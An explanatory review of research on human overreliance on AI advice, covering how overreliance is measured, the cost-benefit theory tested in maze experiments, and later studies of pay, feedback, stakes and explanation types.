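# Explanations, debate and other decision-time interventions against overreliance on AI: how well they work

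## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on AI occurs when a person who has the final say on a decision accepts wrong advice from an AI system. The advice may be a diagnosis, a face match, a block of code or a legal citation. Researchers in human–computer interaction, psychology and machine learning have tried to reduce overreliance by changing what users see or must do when deciding, and by changing the model itself.

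A fairly ordinary example of overreliance is a brief that a lawyer filed in Delaware in January 2026 after revising it with a generative AI tool. The judge, Will (2026), recorded in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the opposing side found fictitious citations and fabricated quotations in the brief, and that counsel admitted filing it without verifying the citations. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the misstatements of law. The court fined him $2,500. InternetUA (2026) reported in *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати* that he had headed a subcommittee on AI and trained colleagues in such tools. He presumably knew that language models invent citations, but this general knowledge did not lead him to check the ones in his brief.

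In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished "misuse" of automation from "disuse". *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) equates these terms with overreliance and under-reliance. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the underlying tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement even when more accurate information contradicts it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of this bias and describes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, someone acts on a bad recommendation without checking it against other sources. Experiments on AI advice mostly concern errors of commission. A Kentucky lawsuit alleges one by a detective, who the plaintiff says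 relied solely on a face-recognition match that put the wrong man in jail. A federal judge refused to dismiss the suit in November 2026 (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026), but the allegations remain unproven.

Romeo and Conti summarise earlier reviews of automation bias, which named trust and cognitive overload as its main drivers. Those reviews also found that people are more likely to trust an output too much when it is harder to verify.

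### Four outcomes

Measuring how often people overrely on AI takes an experiment, because a single lawsuit can't show a rate. The experimenter gives people a series of decisions with known answers, shows them AI advice that is wrong in a known share of cases, and records what they do. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
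| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines the overreliance rate as the share of wrong AI advice that people accept, and the under-reliance rate as the share of right advice that they reject. Because the two rates are calculated from different pieces of advice, a person can score badly on both.

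Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, as opposed to accepting more or less advice overall. Complementarity means that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, and it is the usual justification for keeping a person in the process.

### How overreliance and accuracy are connected

Take a task with two options, so that anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. Let p be the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice that people accept, and o the overreliance rate. A final decision can be right because the person accepted right advice, which happens in p·a of cases, or because the person rejected wrong advice, which happens in (1 − p)(1 − o) of cases. Hence

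accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − o)

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum in different notation. With more than two options, the second term is smaller because a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

The formula allows overreliance and accuracy to fall together. Suppose an AI system gives correct advice in 80 of 100 cases, and a designer adds a warning that makes users more suspicious.

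| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 76 (a = 95%) | 68 (a = 85%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 12 (o = 60%) | 8 (o = 40%) |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Right final decisions (of 100) | 84 | 80 |

The warning reduces overreliance by 20 percentage points but makes users less accurate overall. They catch four more of the AI system's errors but reject eight more of its right answers. Their accuracy falls from above the system's own 80% to exactly 80%, which the designer could have had by using the system alone. If the designer reported only the drop in overreliance, the warning would look like a success.

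Subtracting the old accuracy from the new gives the general condition. An intervention that lowers both rates produces a net gain only if

(1 − p) × (fall in o) > p × (fall in a)

When 80% of the AI's advice is right (p = 0.8), an intervention is a net benefit only if overreliance falls by more than four percentage points for each percentage point of right advice that users newly reject. This threshold applies when both kinds of error are equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold is divided by k, so a very cautious interface may be worthwhile where k is large, as in cancer screening.

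*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found a trade-off between overreliance and under-reliance in an experiment comparing three roles for an AI assistant. When the assistant played devil's advocate, it reduced overreliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI's performance was high or low. When it acted as a plain recommender, it increased overreliance and reduced under-reliance.

### Discrimination and the readiness to accept

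What happened to the users in the invented example? They became harder to persuade, and no better at spotting errors. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for separating a person's sensitivity from their bias, puts numbers on this. Treat accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Then

d′ = z(a) − z(o)  and  c = −½ [z(a) + z(o)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. The value d′ measures discrimination and is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The value c measures the general leaning: negative for a person inclined to accept, positive for one inclined to reject. In the example d′ goes from 1.39 to 1.29, almost no change, while c moves from −0.95 to −0.39. The warning did nearly all its work on c.

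*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance in these terms as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. It also covers a correction for tests with only a few errors. These tests often produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite, so analysts add half a count to the numerator and one to the total.

People appear to be poor at telling right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people's own first answer clashed with the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and show a clear tendency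 to keep one's own answer.

So when these people initially disagreed with the AI, they more often ignored good advice than followed bad advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, describe overreliance as the most frequent error in the experiments before theirs. Procedure probably explains some of the difference. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who commit to an answer before seeing advice may anchor on that answer. Counting only disagreements also leaves out every case in which the person and the AI made the same mistake.

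Adjusting c cannot substitute for discrimination. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong will on average never beat an AI that is right more than half the time, whatever share of its advice they accept. Such a person does best by accepting all of the advice, which means an overreliance rate of 100%.

### Why trust ratings and accuracy are not enough

Many experiments ask participants how much they trust the system. Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, whereas overreliance concerns how a person acts on a particular piece of advice. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. Someone in a hurry may accept the output of a system they distrust. Researchers also could not tell from a lower trust rating whether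 people had stopped accepting wrong advice or right advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, most of which also collected ratings. They concluded that impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether reliance is appropriate.

Overall accuracy has a different defect, in that it can rise by the same amount whether overreliance falls or rises. In a hypothetical case from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right 70% of the time and users accept half of its advice at random, so their accuracy is 50%. One intervention leads them to accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another leads them to accept 90%, and the 10% they reject is all correct advice. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but the overreliance rate falls from 50% to zero under the first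 intervention and rises to 100% under the second.

The overall acceptance rate is also not enough on its own. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people accept two-thirds of its advice, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. A low overreliance rate is not enough either, since people can reach zero by rejecting all advice. A study has to report acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice separately.

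*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same share of advice but chooses perfectly which advice to accept. The difference between their scores is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. The rest of the participants' shortfall from the best attainable score comes from accepting too much or too little advice.

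### Agreement by chance

Even the overreliance rate can mislead, because a person may agree with wrong advice without being influenced by it. Someone who ignores the AI and guesses at random will match its wrong answers 50% of the time when there are two options and 25% of the time when there are four. An overreliance rate of 50% is therefore consistent with no influence in a two-option task, but is twice the chance level in a four-option one.

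Chance is only a rough baseline, because people and AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Berger and colleagues used their data to simulate a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles disagreements between the AI and a first person. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time. Those decisions would ordinarily be counted as overreliance, although nobody had received any advice.

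One safeguard in measuring overreliance is a control group that works without AI. Another is to ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice and to analyse only the cases where the two differ, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, reliance can't be inferred when the first answer already matches the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses this second method to count overreliance, and Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) built a two-part measure on the same idea in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Researchers still disagree over which measure to use.

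### When the AI is better than its user

The net-gain condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. To break even, an intervention must reduce overreliance by p/(1 − p) percentage points for each point of right advice lost, where p is the share of the time the AI is right. That is one point when the AI is right half the time, nine when it is right 90% of the time, and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. At 99%, even an intervention that cut overreliance from 100% to zero would lower accuracy if it made people reject slightly more than 1% of right advice. Users also have less room for useful disagreement. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that to have any chance of outperforming the AI, users must accept more than 40% of its advice if it is right 70% of the time, and more than 80% if it is right 90% of the time.

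In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. On their own they were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by taking more of its advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance still matters as AI systems improve, because the systems' outputs become more convincing and their errors harder to detect, while legal and social reasons for human oversight remain. Users who could not have solved a problem alone also have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's, so they need another way to check it. A useful intervention has to help these users tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones, because making them warier is not enough.

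### Where to intervene

A decision-time intervention changes what the user sees or must do while deciding and leaves the model as it is. Several families have been the subject of experiments:

- Explanations present grounds for the advice, such as highlighted words, a worked solution or a written rationale.
- Verifiable explanations let the user check whether the answer is right, as a path drawn through a maze does in the experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues.
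- Dissenting explanations come from a second model that predicts a different answer.
- Debate has two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer, right or wrong.
- Cognitive forcing makes users think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or by delaying the AI's.

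Training-time remedies change the model itself so that people can more easily rely on its outputs correctly. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest reward functions that account for unwarranted certainty, so that a model learns to express doubt when it should. In the formula, a decision-time intervention can change only a and o, while training can also change p. A remedy that raises p will raise accuracy even among users who accept every output.

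## The cost-benefit theory and the maze experiments that tested it

By the early 2020s, experimenters had repeatedly found that people accepted wrong AI advice about as often with an explanation as without one, and sometimes more often. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) summarises the reasons researchers gave. Explanations might raise trust whatever they contain, anchor people on the AI's answer, or take more effort to check than people will put in. On this view, overreliance is an inevitable product of biases in human thinking.

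Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that overreliance is a choice, which people may make without being aware of it, and that it depends on how much effort the alternatives take. They pointed out that people don't always accept what an AI offers in everyday life. People rarely use a suggested reply for an important email to their boss, for example, and they override a virtual assistant that misunderstands a request.

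### Accepting, solving or checking

A person with AI advice can accept it, ignore it and do the task alone, or check it, using the explanation if there is one. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks adopting the AI's errors. Doing the task alone or checking the advice takes time and thought but should catch some errors. According to the theory, people choose whichever option seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier than doing the task alone and worth the extra effort compared with accepting the advice.

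Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier explanations failed because they didn't save people any work. In one earlier experiment, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, which they could do at a glance. In another, they estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. Checking the explanation meant estimating several amounts and adding them up, which was no easier than estimating the total.

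Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, wrote down a similar argument as an inequality. Suppose a right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task alone takes effort worth λ. The AI is right with probability P_AI and the person, working alone, with probability P_H. Someone who simply maximises their expected return accepts the advice when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

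If solving a task took no effort, people would accept an AI's answer only when the AI was at least as accurate as they were. Because solving does take effort, they will accept answers from a less accurate AI, and so can overrely without making any mistake in reasoning. For instance, if a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one earns nothing and solving takes effort worth 4 points, someone who would be right 95% of the time alone will accept advice from any AI that is right at least 55% of the time.

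This inequality compares only accepting and solving. The table adds checking and uses invented values for an AI that is right 80% of the time. Each entry is 10 points times the chance of a right answer, minus the effort.

| Strategy | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Solve the maze alone | 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0 | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 |
| Check the AI's route from written directions | 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0 | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 |
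| Check the AI's route from a highlighted path | 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0 | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 |

In the easy maze, solving it alone is already better than accepting the AI's answer, so an explanation changes nothing. In the hard maze, accepting is the best option unless the person has a highlighted path. A 50-point reward for a right answer makes even solving alone (43.5) better than accepting (40). A more accurate AI makes accepting more attractive. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accepting is worth 9.0, and checking the highlighted path is no longer worth the effort. So explanations must become easier to check as models improve, or people will stop checking them.

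Vasconcelos and colleagues drew five predictions from the theory:

1. The harder the task, the more an explanation reduces overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer alone.
2. The easier an explanation is to understand, the less people overrely.
3. The more money a correct answer earns, the less people overrely.
4. The harder the task, the more people value an explanation.
5. The easier an explanation is to understand, the more people value the AI's help.

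### The maze task

Each participant saw a maze with a starting point and four possible exits, and had to pick the exit that the start led to. Using four exits rather than two keeps agreement by chance low. The task needs no special knowledge, and the researchers could make it harder by enlarging the maze from 10×10 (easy) to 25×25 (medium) or 50×50 (hard). Six online workers tried the mazes beforehand. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard one only if at least one failed.

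The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 80% were right, close to the 83.5% that people got right on their own in pilot studies. Participants therefore had no reason to defer to the AI on the grounds that it was more accurate than they were. The explanation showed the AI's route, either as a highlighted path on the maze or as written directions such as "left, up, right". The route went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong and was correct otherwise.

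Participants first practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether their answer was correct. They then did the real test without feedback. In Study 1, half of the participants did 30 easy and medium mazes, and the AI gave a wrong answer on six of them. The other participants did 15 mazes, all hard.

The five studies involved 731 people in total. The individual sample sizes add up to more because Studies 2 and 3 reused data from earlier participants.

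### Results on overreliance

The table gives the main comparisons from Studies 1, 2 and 4. A positive number means people overrelied more in the condition named first. The researchers counted a difference as real if its interval excluded zero.

| Study | Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer only: medium mazes against easy | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| 1 | Easy mazes: answer only against highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
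| 1 | Medium mazes: answer only against highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | Hard mazes: answer only against highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| 2 | Medium mazes: written directions against highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Hard mazes: written directions against highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 4 | Hard mazes: $0.01 bonus against $0.50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
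| 4 | Hard mazes: answer only against highlighted path | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

These differences are almost certainly in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. The appendix gives the regression formulas but not the scale. The differences can't be in percentage points, because one interval in Study 3 reaches 154. Differences in log-odds have no upper limit, and they grow towards infinity when one rate is zero, as it was in that comparison.

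In Study 1's hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 5.7 times as high without the path as with it (e^1.74 ≈ 5.7). The paper shows the actual rates only in a chart, so the conversion here uses an illustrative overreliance rate of 60% without the path, which is odds of 1.5. Dividing by 5.7 gives odds of 0.26, or a rate of about 21% with the path. The ends of the interval correspond to 38% and 9%. If the starting rate was 80%, the path would have reduced it to about 41%. These figures describe a typical participant, and the average change across all participants would be somewhat smaller.

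**Study 1 (340 people)** tested the effect of difficulty. Without explanations, people overrelied much more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in easy or medium mazes but reduced it in hard ones. An exploratory analysis found that the highlighted path also made people more accurate in hard mazes.

The result for hard mazes is convincing, but the claim that explanations do nothing in easy ones is weaker. The interval for easy mazes is so wide that the path could have raised or lowered the odds of overreliance several-fold. The researchers also analysed the hard mazes in a separate model and reported no direct test of whether the reduction was larger there than in easier mazes, which is the comparison Prediction 1 makes.

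**Study 2 (340 people, 170 of them new)** compared two kinds of explanation. People overrelied less with a highlighted path than with written directions, in both medium and hard mazes. Written directions did not reduce overreliance compared with the AI's answer alone at any difficulty. This fits the theory, since following a long list of turns through a maze is about as much work as solving it. However, the researchers recruited the written-directions group after Study 1 and did not randomly assign participants between the two kinds of explanation.

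**Study 3 (286 people, 31 of them new)** made errors even easier to see, in hard mazes only. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. For 15 others, it continued beyond the wall in blue. Nobody in the blue-path condition accepted a wrong answer (0% overreliance), but with so few people, the true share of users who would sometimes accept one could still be as high as 18%. The path that stopped at the wall led to less overreliance than no explanation, but not clearly less than the ordinary highlighted path.

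The blue path is also an odd kind of explanation, because the software must detect that the AI has gone through a wall before it can change the colour. A system that can detect this error could withhold or correct the answer instead. Study 3 shows that people act on an obvious sign of error, but it doesn't show how a designer could produce such a sign for a task in which software can't already detect the error.

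**Study 4 (114 people)** tested whether higher pay reduces overreliance. Everyone did hard mazes, half of them for $0.01 per correct answer and half for $0.50. The higher bonus reduced the odds of overreliance by a factor of about 2.5. A starting rate of 60% would fall to about 37%. The highlighted path had a larger effect than the fiftyfold increase in pay, reducing the odds by a factor of about 12.

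### Putting a price on an explanation

Study 5, with 76 people, tested how much participants valued explanations. It adapted a psychology method called cognitive effort discounting, which measures how much pay people will give up to avoid mental effort. In each of five rounds, participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits, or with the answer and an explanation for fewer credits. The offer with an explanation started at 50 credits and changed with each choice.

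If someone chose the harder option, the explanation was evidently not worth a loss of 50 credits to them, so the next offer rose halfway to 100. A person who always chose the harder option would see offers of 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 and 96.9, and end at 98.4. The value of the explanation is 100 minus the final figure, or 1.6 credits for this person.

When someone chose the explanation, the next offer should have fallen, to find the lowest offer they would accept. The researchers say it did, but their printed formula sets each new offer to the average of the current offer and the previous one, starting from a previous offer of zero. Someone who always chose the explanation would then see offers of 50, 25, 37.5, 31.25 and 34.4, and end at 32.8. The third offer rises when it should fall. Under this formula, no explanation could be valued at more than about 67 credits, whereas a proper halving search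 would have reached 98. The formula may be a misprint. If the researchers used it in the experiment, the results understate how much the keenest participants valued explanations.

People valued a highlighted path 17.0 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones (interval 5.2 to 28.7). In medium mazes, they valued it 18.6 credits more than written directions (9.5 to 27.8). Both results match the predictions. The sums were tiny, though. In a medium maze, 100 credits were worth $0.10, so the second difference was less than two cents.

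Study 5 is still useful evidence for the theory. Someone who intends to accept the AI's answer without checking it has no reason to give up pay for a picture of its route, so participants' willingness to do so suggests that they planned to use the picture. However, the paper sometimes describes the harder option as doing the maze with only the AI's answer, and sometimes as doing it alone. If participants understood it as working alone, part of the pay they gave up was for the answer itself.

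### The predictions that failed

Two of the hypotheses in Study 1 failed. The researchers expected highlighted paths to reduce overreliance in medium mazes, and the estimate was in that direction, but its interval included zero. They suggested afterwards that medium mazes were not hard enough. The results tables in the 2023 paper and its 2022 version show no clear difference in overreliance for easier tasks or medium mazes. However, the caption of the 2023 summary table reports a reduction in easier tasks, and a figure caption in the 2022 version reports one in medium mazes.

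The other failed prediction concerned need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys thinking hard, which the researchers measured with six questions. They expected people who scored high to check the AI's answers anyway, and so to benefit less from explanations in hard mazes. They found no such pattern (0.35, interval −0.76 to 1.49). They did find it in medium mazes, but in an exploratory analysis done after they had seen the data.

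The appendix describes a more serious failure in two preregistered studies that the team began before the maze experiments. These tested the same idea with a reading task, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia and the AI highlighted its answer in the text. The team saw no large effect and stopped early, with far fewer participants than planned. Their explanation is that reading five paragraphs was not really hard, since many participants reported skimming for key words.

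That may well be right, but the theory is easy to reconcile with a negative result. If explanations make no difference, one can say that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not measure effort separately from its effect on overreliance. The theory would be easier to test if researchers timed how long people took to solve each task and to check each explanation, then used those times to predict where explanations would help.

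### How strongly the mazes support the theory

The maze experiments show that an explanation can reduce overreliance without the interface forcing anyone to think, but the reason is less certain. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that people choose to check when checking takes little effort. But a highlighted path through a wall is also easier to spot than an illegal turn in a list of directions. With the same effort, people will catch more errors with the highlighted path, even if they don't weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Studies 1 to 3 can't separate a change in willingness to check from a change in ability to spot errors. Study 4 comes closest to separating them because it changed the pay while keeping the mazes and explanations the same.

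The explanations were also unusually good. A route through a maze contains everything a person needs to judge the answer, and a wrong answer always came with a visible fault. People can't check answers this way with most AI explanations, such as highlighted words in a review. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this and leave applying their theory to such explanations for future work. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says developers have few techniques that make checking much less work than doing the task, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some." *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) accepts the logic of the theory but argues that it is too limited to generalise to explainable AI as a whole.

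The experiments had other artificial features. The stakes were low, and some participants enjoyed the puzzles, which motivated them to think in a way that work might not. In pilot studies, small changes to the interface, such as adding a progress bar, naming the AI or telling people how accurate it was, altered the results. The researchers reasonably chose the most neutral version each time, but real products have progress bars and named assistants.

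The paper also doesn't report separately how often people accepted correct advice. The rise in accuracy in hard mazes suggests that highlighted paths did not make people reject many correct answers. There is no similar evidence about the bonuses in Study 4, and higher pay may have made people warier of all advice.

### Later experiments with pay and feedback

Changing people's incentives is the cleanest test of the theory that they choose to overrely, but later experiments that did this produced conflicting results.

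The most favourable evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). The researchers used questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group got neither bonuses nor feedback.

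Among people who consulted the assistant, pay and feedback reduced overreliance from 80.0% to 57.7% and raised acceptance of right advice from 87.6% to 92.2%. The discrimination measure introduced earlier, d′, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so these people became better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. It isn't clear from this design whether the money or the feedback was responsible. Even with both, people still followed most of the wrong advice they consulted. They were right on 45.5% of questions where the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they had to answer without it.

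Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments does not support the theory and may count against it. If the theory is right, a 30-second limit on each question should increase overreliance, because it makes careful thought harder. But people who consulted the assistant followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. People with the limit also did not consult the assistant more often, though perhaps the limit discouraged them from typing a question to it.

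In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In three experiments with about 2,500 people, some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

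The money helped a little. In the two experiments where people had to request the AI's advice, they did so for 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 otherwise. In the third experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the share of correct answers rose from 7% to 14%, half of what people managed without AI. The share of questions that people declined to answer rose from 1% to 7%, compared with 39% among people who had the same incentives but no AI.

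With automatic advice and money at stake, these participants got about 14% of questions right and 79% wrong, losing an average of 6.5 cents per question. Declining to answer would have cost them nothing and taken no effort, so they were not making a sensible trade between effort and reward. They probably didn't suspect the advice was wrong. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, people with access to AI rated theirs at about 75 out of 100, compared with 30 to 38 for people without it.

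This fits the theory if people act on the benefits they perceive. Someone who believes the AI is right sees nothing to gain from checking, however much is at stake. Easy checking and high stakes are therefore not enough to make people check; they also need some reason to expect errors. Participants in the maze experiments had a reason, because the AI had made mistakes during practice and they had received feedback on them. We can't tell from Marcoccia and colleagues' design how well people distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice, since almost all of the advice was wrong and any increase in suspicion would have improved the score.

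Holstein and colleagues paid people extra for working without the AI, rather than raising the reward for every correct answer. Their inequality implies that a bonus of λ/P_H for each correct answer someone reaches alone would exactly cancel the temptation to save effort. They tested the idea with 180 people who classified distorted images. One group earned £0.06 for any correct answer. A second earned £0.03, plus £0.03 if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned £0.03, plus £0.06 if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

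The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved the combined performance of people and AI. The bonus on every image encouraged people to pursue the extra payment at the expense of accuracy, because it rewarded them for ignoring the AI even where the AI was better. The targeted bonus depends on confidence scores that reliably identify where the AI performs poorly, and those scores could also be used to decide which cases to send to a person.

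### When higher stakes do not help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction about money on a realistic task and found no reduction in overreliance. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low and its accuracy was only 60.5%. Some participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their judgements right.

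The bonus made people take longer, and it raised the accuracy of those without AI help from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong. But it didn't make people resist wrong advice. Those who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than people without help. The comparison isn't perfect, because the groups with both a bonus and AI help took part a week after the others.

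*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found the opposite of what the theory predicts. Participants examined mock X-rays of invented creatures and diagnosed a bone disease, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and people could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, and they could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%.

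The high-stakes group spent longer on each decision but overrelied on the AI more and was no more accurate. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct first answer when the AI disagreed, but this was not the case in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that the task left people unsure of their own judgement, and that they deferred to the AI under pressure.

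The study analyzed only 52 people, and it is doubtful whether the stakes felt different to the two groups, since both gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5. The bonus also depended on overall accuracy, and people in the high-stakes group earned no bonus below 75%, so those who expected to fall short had little to gain from taking more care on any single case. The result is a reason not to assume that high stakes protect against overreliance, but it's too weak to show that they generally make it worse.

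Taken with the other experiments, it does suggest a condition on the third prediction, which is that higher stakes can help only if extra effort lets people find the AI's mistakes. A participant who tries harder on a hard maze can trace the route and see the wall, but one who looks longer at an ambiguous X-ray may learn nothing new.

### Cheaper checking outside the maze

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task also tests the cost side of the theory. One group saw only the fact-checker's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. This saved people the work of finding sources but gave them no answer to accept. On sentences that the fact-checker got right, this group was 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people without help. On sentences that it got wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference too small to count as an improvement, but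 with no sign of overreliance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did better still when the fact-checker was right, and considerably worse when it was wrong.

So material that makes checking easier can help on a realistic task, at least if the interface doesn't also offer an answer. People with evidence spent longer on each sentence than people without help. They seem to have used the evidence to check more carefully, which fits the theory.

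People may also learn from each other whether to check AI output. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who influence their peers. Overreliance rose and verification collapsed when users could see others relying on AI without verifying its output, but nearly everyone came to verify when they could see others doing so. Where overreliance was most dangerous, the effort needed to verify was among the strongest influences on how much users overrelied. Even so, making verification easier did not reduce the harm once unverified use had become visible. The simulation contains no data from real users, so its results can only suggest what to look for.

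The benefit of showing evidence did not last in Jain and colleagues' experiments. When they later returned to the same pool of participants, accuracy without help on the difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and showing evidence no longer improved it. The theory predicts this, because an explanation adds little once people can easily do the task themselves. Showing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now reduced accuracy to 70.0%. These practised participants were better than the fact-checker on these sentences, but some still followed its answer instead of their own judgement.

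## Experiments with explanations that argue but do not prove

Few tasks allow an explanation as easy to check as a highlighted path through a maze. When a system predicts whether a student will fail a course or assesses whether a used car is overpriced, its explanation usually contains only reasons for the answer, and the system can produce reasons for wrong answers too.

### Highlights, examples and written rationales

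Highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to find them. One is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the model's output changes. Another, called LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near the case being explained, and uses the simple model's weights as importance scores. When the input is a table, the interface can draw the scores as bars next to entries such as age or occupation. A long bar next to "occupation" means the prediction depended heavily on occupation. Someone who doesn't already know how much occupation should matter can't tell from the bar whether the prediction is right.

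Similar examples are past cases that resemble the present one, often shown with their true outcomes. They give the user new facts, but the present case may turn out differently.

Language models usually give a written rationale, text that supports their answer, without being asked. Some also write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning, and a product can show these steps to users. Sun distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. A rationale can be plausible without being faithful, and the answer can be wrong even when the rationale is both.

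### The argument from verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. On this view, an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its answer, matters little for a single decision. A list of every weight in a large model would be perfectly faithful but useless to the person deciding. A proof would be useful even if the model had reached its answer some other way.

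They compare good explanations to certificates in computer science. Working out whether a network's points can be coloured with three colours, so that no two connected points match, may take exponentially long, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. Similarly, a good explanation would let a person quickly check an answer that took the AI much longer to find.

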